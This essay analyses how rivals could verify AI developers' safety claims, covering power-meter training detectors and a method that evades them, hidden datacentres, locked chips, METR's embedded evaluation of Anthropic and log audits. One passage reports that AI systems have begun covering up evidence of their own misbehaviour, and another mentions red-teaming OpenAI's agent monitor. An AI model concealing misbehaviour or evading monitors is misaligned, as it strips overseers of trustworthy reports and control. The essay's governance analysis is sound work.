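*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held at a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need to look for alarms on many chips at once.

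A rival is more likely to get a meter on the power cable into a datacentre than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from such a meter's readings. In large training runs, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, and the meter can pick up this rhythm. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that no one had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

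They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one defeated the method, by varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs. A frontier run lasts for weeks, so it would almost certainly be detected if each day were an independent chance to catch it. But the days probably aren't independent, since a trick that works one day is likely to work the next.

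The most useful result for a signalling argument is that hiding a training run takes extra compute, which only a deceiver would need. In small-scale training, the disguised run needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, though, a deceiver would make up the loss in about four to nine months. The evidence also comes from simulated data centres, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

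None of these detectors can tell safety research from capability research. They tell training from inference, which helps to verify a cap on run size or a promise to stop training altogether, but alignment researchers train models too. Automated researchers use their chips mostly for inference when they read code, plan experiments and look for a better algorithm, so a deceiver could make a lot of progress while a detector showed only permitted work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving inspectors temporary access to code so that they can label examples for a classifier, but they think it is unclear whether such classifiers would work between states.

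### The data centre nobody declared

Meters only cover the buildings a sender declares. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small an undeclared facility must be to escape notice. Satellites can usually find one with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

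The estimate of what satellites can see assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a state actively conceals a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think a rival cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The estimate also rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Sales records reduce the number of chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. However, knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in, and a sender can also use chips that belong to someone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced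 developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A company could honour a cap in its own data centres and rent more compute elsewhere through an intermediary.

Hidden facilities become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. At a realistic 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about 29. If training becomes six times as efficient in a year, the 10,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model in about 48 days. Another LessWrong user in the discussion of Anthropic's disclosure concluded that covert projects are easier than advocates of a pause had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

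Chip tracking would work better for new hardware than for old. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, so governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today. It would not find chips that a sender had already placed at an unregistered site.

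### Chips that are off, locked or shared

Because it is hard to show what a chip is doing, a sender could instead promise to limit its use of chips. It could switch some of them off, accept hardware that cannot run without permission, or let its rival help decide when the chips may run.

Switched-off chips are the easiest to check, because a power meter shows whether they are running and nobody has to interpret what they are computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. The full text of the draft would also require governments to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise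 treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort.

A shutdown may not show whether a company is honest. Suppose it costs an honest company and a deceiver 8 each, and that being believed is worth 10 to the honest company and 15 to the deceiver. If 5 of the deceiver's 15 comes from a lead it hopes to build in secret, it loses that 5 when its chips are off. Being believed is then worth 10 to each company, so both accept the shutdown. Like a large enough penalty, the shutdown restrains a deceiver without identifying it. The restraint lasts only while the chips stay off and the company has no others. Switching them back on might take only hours, so the rival needs a meter it can read continuously and a response it can start quickly.

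Locked chips could keep doing useful work. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Ansari proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block would check a licence and count down an allowance of computation. Ansari calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat many blocks instead of one switch. But whoever issues the licences could stop the chips, and few governments would give that power to a rival or to a rival's chip company.

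Joint control is meant to prevent breaches of an agreement, whereas escrow lets a third party seize chips after a breach. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that would sit beside the chip, monitor its inputs and outputs, and block any computation that breaks the agreed rules. Changing the rules would require the approval of several parties, and the chip would disable itself if someone tampered with it. Publishing the design would let each side look for back doors, but Baker and colleagues list checking that a finished chip matches its design as an open problem.

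This hardware does not exist yet. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement hardware still exists mostly in policy proposals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even after production starts, older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees. Joint control would not settle the argument about purpose either. If the rule is "safety research only", someone still has to write it in a form that a processor can apply. If each side has to approve the other's projects, a rival could block honest safety work just to slow a competitor down.

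A sender could get some of the benefit now by shutting down most of its chips and keeping a small pool running. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips needs 10,000 for its safety research. If it switches off the other 90,000 and lets its rival meter them, the rival has to trust the company's label on only the 10,000 still running. An honest company would sacrifice a lot by doing this, since it would have no chips left to serve its customers. A state under threat of war therefore seems more likely to accept it than a company with investors.

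The reassurance would also fade as algorithms improved. If they became six times as efficient each year, the remaining 10,000 chips could, after about 15 months, train a model as capable as all 100,000 could have trained at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as limiting compute. That restriction could rule out much of the safety research a sender is trying to defend, if that research involves training models and improving how they learn.

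## What can inspectors and embedded researchers establish?

A meter can show that a company's chips are busy, but someone working alongside its researchers could find out what the chips are being used for. They could read project plans, ask engineers what they did last week, and compare the answers with what the company tells the public. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in outside evaluators of this kind. These evaluators have established a good deal so far, but not yet what a suspicious competitor most wants to know.

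### A pledge and its first two months

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei wanted this mainly so that others could verify any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

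According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators would get desks and badges and could publish their key findings without editorial control. They could also say what access they did not get. That right matters a lot to a rival, because a company cannot quietly keep evaluators away from an awkward subject if they can report the refusal.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan within hours, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These statements committed them to nothing, because nobody had yet written down any terms. Ough also points out that the plan might reduce pressure on the companies from legislators, which would benefit a deceptive company as much as an honest one.

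On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's promise.

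Anthropic had moved sooner, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would therefore see this information in private, then publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

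Six METR employees moved into Anthropic, with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could make them redact certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions were accurate, and METR's November assessment made clear how they differed.

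### What METR found

METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to 29 October, and published it on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also saw scores for models Anthropic had not released. They learned when such models became available to most employees but did not ask to try them, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

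METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research. It relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Question | METR's answer | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times as fast | Most of the team agreed; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them |
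| How fast have AECI scores risen since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8; other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times as fast | METR offers two explanations for the lower figure |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from AI? | Perhaps 80% | A subjective guess with substantial uncertainty |
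| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No | Confident |

The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The 95% interval is also too narrow, because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A competitor who read only that headline figure would have missed most of these qualifications.

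In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was sensible because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. An evaluator who could interview staff but not see any measurements might have reported an acceleration several times too large.

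METR also compared what Anthropic said in public with what it wrote in private. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

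A comparison like that would be valuable for testing a safety research claim. A deceptive company can write a misleading press release in an afternoon, but its engineers need true instructions to do their work. If evaluators can read internal plans and choose whom to interview, the company must either keep a second set of documents or mislead its own staff. Both take a lot of work that an honest company doesn't have to do.

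METR's assessment provides almost no evidence about that claim, though, because it measured how fast Anthropic was moving, not what the research was for. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have addressed the claim much more directly, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

An honest company might drop such a check because nobody can agree on what counts as safety research or because the figures would take too long to assemble, while a deceiver would drop it to hide the answer. If, to use invented figures, honest companies drop the check 30% of the time and deceivers 60%, a rival that initially saw a 30% chance that the company was honest should lower that to about 18%. A rival that thinks both types are equally likely to withdraw should not change its estimate. The rival knows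 about the withdrawal only because METR was free to mention it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that would make this harder to miss. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. If Anthropic had first published a claim about its compute split, and METR had then announced that it could not test the claim, readers would have understood much more clearly what information they lacked. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

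### The evidence that readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had taken place, and say which conclusions depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

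Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to redact them, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but a deceiver would give the same reason.

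*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes the general problem. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure a rival that the state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that the rival can use the information against it. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, so the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

Suppose a rival will relax only if inspectors would expose a deceptive company more than 75% of the time, and an honest company gains 10 if the rival relaxes. The honest company can choose among three levels of access.

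| What inspectors see | Chance of exposing a deceiver | Cost to an honest company if its rival learns the same things |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers and interviews | 20% | 1 |
| Internal metrics and planning documents as well | 50% | 5 |
| Code, experiment logs and training data as well | 80% | 12 |

Only the deepest access would satisfy the rival, but the company would lose more by granting it than it would gain from the rival's trust. The company therefore offers the middle option, the rival remains unconvinced, and both are worse off than if the company could have proved its honesty without losing much.

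The conflict between verification and secrecy is unusually sharp in AI research. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an experiment log that shows whether an agent was working on alignment also records what the agent tried and whether it worked, which is information a competitor would want. Similarly, estimates of algorithmic progress would help outsiders judge METR's conclusion, but they would also help other developers judge which lines of research are productive.

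A company could try to avoid this problem by using a confidential evaluator, who sees everything but tells the rival only the conclusion. The cost of the deepest access might then fall from 12 to 4, which an honest company would accept. But the rival must trust the evaluator. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the evaluator would overlook or soften bad news, the 80% becomes 72%, and the arrangement fails again.

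The company has to trust the evaluator too. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that works inside several competing companies would be a very attractive target.

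### Is METR a real check?

Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* four days after Amodei's essay and answered with a flat no. The objections concern METR's independence, size and authority.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees use the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that one recent $10 million grant was deliberately routed this way but admits having no proof.

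METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of about 28 weeks of one person's time to examine one of the largest research efforts in the world.

METR also has no power to compel anything, unlike a bank supervisor, who works for the government and can get bankers prosecuted. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, although *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls the access permanent on the basis of Amodei's promise. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

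METR's record is the best answer to the charge that evaluators are too friendly to their hosts, because it has published facts that an evaluator mainly interested in pleasing its host would have left out. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A survey of staff provided little evidence, and Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence. In November it disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

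The November finding is a weaker test of independence, because it suited Anthropic. Amodei had already said that AI was speeding up his company's research and had cited this as a reason to slow the industry down. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

A friendly evaluator can still be useful. Suppose one clears every honest company and 60% of deceivers. Its approval would raise the probability a rival assigns to the company being honest only from 0.30 to 0.42, but its disapproval would be conclusive, because it never rejects an honest company. A rival should therefore give the most weight to METR's criticisms.

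The objection about size may become less serious. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and it now has six people inside Anthropic. But money does not solve the shortage of people who understand frontier research and have no connection to the companies that do it. That shortage affects the whole field. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the field's science as well as its independence.

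I find no good reply to the question of authority within the voluntary arrangement, and Amodei has not really offered one. He has asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's pledge. According to The Decoder, he called in an earlier essay for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

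### Who chooses the inspector

METR has its position at Anthropic because Anthropic, the sender, chose it. A neutral body, a government or the rival could choose the inspectors instead, but each option would involve a tradeoff.

| Who chooses | What inspectors can see | What they can publish | Who can end the access | Who is likely to believe them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender | Whatever it allows, which may be a lot | Conclusions, with evidence subject to redaction | The sender, at any time | People who already half trust the sender |
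| A neutral body | What the members agreed in advance | Reports to all members, under agreed secrecy rules | A member that leaves, which everyone would notice | Both sides, if both helped to appoint it |
| A government | What the law lets it demand | What the government allows | Lawmakers or a later government | Competitors at home, but few rival states |
| The rival | What it can bargain for | Whatever it likes, unless the agreement forbids it | Either side | The rival |

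The proposed US SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Companies could not remove them for asking awkward questions, which addresses Gyges's complaint about authority. But the bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

US government evaluators could help OpenAI believe Anthropic's safety research claims, since both companies answer to the same government. They would do little to help the Chinese government believe either company. A Chinese official who suspects an American lab of secretly working for the US government would hardly trust that government's inspectors.

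A rival's own inspectors need nobody to vouch for them at home, as was true of the American team outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. But that team watched the plant's exits, while AI inspectors would have to read research, which few companies would let a competitor's engineers do. As a compromise, the sender could approve a list of evaluators and the rival could pick from it. This would let the sender exclude spies and the rival exclude the sender's friends.

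### How often must inspectors succeed?

Whoever chooses the inspectors, they deter a deceiver only if they are likely enough to catch it. Suppose hiding capability work gains a deceiver 90 if inspectors miss it and costs 30 if they find it. With p for the probability of detection, hiding the work is a losing bet when

$$30p > 90(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{90}{90+30} = 0.75$$

One check that catches a deceiver 20% of the time falls far short of the required detection rate, but several independent checks might reach it. The chance that seven such checks all miss is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%, so together they catch about 79% of deceivers. Six would catch about 74%, which is slightly too low.

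A larger penalty reduces the number of checks.

| Loss if caught | Detection must exceed | Independent 20% checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 7 |
| 90 | 50% | 4 |
| 270 | 25% | 2 |

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags an honest company 2% of the time, seven checks will wrongly flag about 13% of honest companies at least once. An honest company may then reasonably refuse the inspections, or insist on a right of appeal that a dishonest company could use to delay the process.

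The calculation for seven checks depends heavily on the checks being independent, and real checks rarely are. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR received non-public evidence as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all three. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have prepared them so that they agreed.

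Computer logs create a similar weakness. Inspectors might use the same logs to count experiments, trace the agents' instructions and see who used which chips. If someone alters the logs, all of these checks fail. AI systems could do this as well as the company, since METR warned in October that they have started to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

Suppose one deceiver in four does its secret work somewhere that none of the seven checks can reach. Each check catches about 27% of the other deceivers, which is still 20% of all deceivers. The seven together now catch only about 66%, which is not enough to deter anyone with the payoffs above. Adding more checks of the same kind could never raise the total above 75%.

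Inspectors do better with evidence that the company did not prepare for them. In one exercise, METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to spend three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Because they chose the attacks themselves, they did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well the system worked. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

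Detecting deception also doesn't help if the rival never learns of it. If inspectors find hidden work 90% of the time, but can persuade the rival in only 80% of those cases because they cannot show their evidence, the effective detection rate is 72%. Redactions can therefore undo the deterrent effect of very good access.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

The United States and China are even less likely than two companies to share raw evidence. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues look at how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they see as complementary, and caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

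Embedded evaluators are a form of oversight, since people judge what they see and others have to trust that judgement. Meters and chip tracking are infrastructure, and they require less trust in people but reveal little about the purpose of the work. Proofs are the most relevant of the three to the conflict between transparency and security, because a proof can convince a rival of one fact while revealing almost nothing else.

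A standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a friend who cannot tell the colours apart. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, and either swaps the balls or does not. You then look at the balls and say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend knows that the balls differ but not which one is red.

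In principle, an AI developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its records satisfy an agreed rule without revealing the records. Proving every step of a large calculation this way has taken far more computing than the calculation itself, so checking a random sample of steps may be more practical.

Every day, the developer would publish a short digital fingerprint of its complete log of computing jobs. Any later change to the log would change the fingerprint. The rival would then pick some jobs at random, and a sealed computer that both sides had examined would rerun them. The computer would report only whether each job matched the log and obeyed the rule. If 1% of the jobs broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Because the developer has to fix the log before it knows which jobs the rival will choose, these draws are close to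 independent, unlike the seven checks that all relied on the same documents.

A rule such as "safety research only" is too vague for a computer to apply. A more specific rule, such as "this job did not read or change the code that trains the next commercial model", would be much easier to apply and would make it harder for a developer to pass off capability work as safety research. Researchers could still tell the commercial team about a useful discovery.

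The log also covers only the computers that feed into it, so a rival would need chip tracking or informants to look for others. Each government would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the sealed computer. Shih and colleagues discuss how countries could develop verification tools that both sides trust, and call for more testing with public authorities and industry. The two governments could start by running the sealed computer on harmless logs, including some in which one side had planted violations, to check whether the computer detects the violations and whether it leaks any information.

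## How much does giving up capability gains show?

A developer that does not want outsiders reading its research can still offer to hold back a finished model or delay training the next one. A rival might reason that only an honest developer would do this, because a deceiver wants a capability lead. That reasoning works if the developer really gives up capability, but with many kinds of restraint it gives up only money.

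The table runs from the restraint that would cost a deceiver least to the one that would cost it most.

| What the developer gives up | What a deceiver would lose | What a deceiver would keep |
|---|---|---|
| The release of a finished model that its own staff go on using | Sales | The model, and all the research it can do |
| Access for most customers | Some sales, and some secrecy about how good the model is | The model, and fees from chosen customers |
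| The start of a training run, for a few weeks | A few weeks on that model | Its experiments, its algorithms and chips that can do other work |
| A whole line of research | New results in that line | The staff, records and chips it needs to start again |
| The means to resume | Its chance of a lead | Whatever it has hidden |

Delaying a release can even lengthen a lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its competitor, and its new model makes AI research 1.5 times as fast. If it sells the model at once and the competitor's researchers use it too, both speed up equally and the lead stays at three months. If the company keeps the model to itself for six months, it does nine months' worth of research while the competitor does six. It loses six months of sales but doubles its lead to six months. An honest company would lose the same sales by delaying, so the delay doesn't help the competitor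 tell an honest company from a dishonest one.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2023 case study on the release of language models, CSET interpreted this delay as a costly signal because Anthropic had given up revenue to avoid intensifying a race.

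The loss was real, since ChatGPT had the market for chat assistants largely to itself that winter. But Anthropic kept the model and everything its staff learned from it. The company said it had used Claude for safety research in the meantime, which is itself a safety research claim that outsiders had no way to check.

How much the delay shows also depends on what Anthropic expected to lose. Few people in mid-2022 foresaw how popular chat assistants would become, and a company that expects modest sales thinks it is giving up little by waiting, even if the wait turns out to be expensive. A young company might also have waited because its product was unfinished or because it had too few chips to serve the public. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders worried about a race, but very weak evidence of what they were doing with the model.

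### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model broadly outperformed Anthropic's two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, so the company was holding back its best product.

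Anthropic did not give up all the revenue. *Behold Mythos!* puts the price of the next version, Mythos 5, at about half that of the preview and twice that of Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, so the chosen customers were paying roughly four times the Opus price for the preview. Anthropic also kept the model for its own use and gained a good deal of attention.

Altman called the announcement fear-based marketing, comparing it to building a bomb and then telling people, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* added that nobody could independently verify Anthropic's claims at the time. But Altman was talking about a competitor's product, and Ding notes that OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI evidently saw some value in limiting who could use such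 models.

Anthropic may have had a selfish motive other than marketing, such as avoiding blame for cyberattacks or stopping competitors from copying the model by training on its answers. The public version that followed, Claude Fable 5, is identical to Mythos 5 except that it refuses prompts about security, biology, chemistry and this kind of copying, and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

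A developer that feared a faster race might well weaken its public model in that way, but so might one that wanted to sell to the public without helping its competitors' research. The restriction on Mythos Preview is better evidence that Anthropic took cyberattacks seriously than evidence that it would give up a lead.

### What Amodei offered to do alone

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and set out three steps. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

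| Step | Who has to act | What they would do | What Anthropic committed to alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer | Give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access | All of it |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries, with government support where the law gets in the way | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
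| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, and verify that others comply | Nothing |

Of the three steps, Anthropic took only one by itself, and that step let people watch its research but did not slow it. The other two were requests to everyone else, as Vonk (2026) pointed out the same day in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Such requests also serve a leader that wants to stay ahead, and Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

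The third step looks even less generous to a Chinese official. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China, which is behind, would have to accept both restraint and continued limits on its supplies.

This second essay, published on 30 November, did describe restraint that Anthropic had undertaken alone. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior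 capability leads, were following.

The transfer of staff is probably the most informative of these measures, because engineers who can train frontier models are scarce and a deceptive developer would badly want them working on its next model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the transferred staff came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. But they could return within days, and an expert in reinforcement learning who works on alignment may also improve capabilities.

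Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. A deceptive developer would want both, since anyone who stole the weights would gain its lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a great sacrifice.

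Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that the promise would delay AI's escape from human control by only 84 days, even if that escape took six more generations of AI and all progress stopped during each wait.

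The real delay would be much shorter, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, going 14 days without it would set research back about 2.8 days, or about 17 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would lose 18 days per generation. The new model may also be used for safety research during the wait, so an outsider checking the promise would have to tell safety work from capability work.

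### A promise that Anthropic could rewrite

Restraint would be stronger evidence to a rival if the developer had bound itself to it in advance. Anthropic seemed to do this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

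Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with Version 3.0 on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause now depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. The February text was not final either, since Anthropic's page for the policy (2026) dates the latest update to 26 May.

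Some people had relied on the old promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him there so that he could not free himself.

The change does not show that Anthropic had been lying. An honest company could also conclude that pausing alone had become dangerous, and Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of quietly breaking it. But a commitment to pause has to withstand competition. The new version also took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so a competitor that had slowed down relying on the old one got no warning.

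Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a training run anyway. This gives a rival some evidence about the company's current leaders, but the rival can't count on another delay, because the company chose this one freely and could choose differently next time.

The old policy did influence others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments, but credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York then put the idea into law. A company cannot repeal an inconvenient law, but a law that requires a framework does not necessarily require a pause.

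### Observing a run that did not happen

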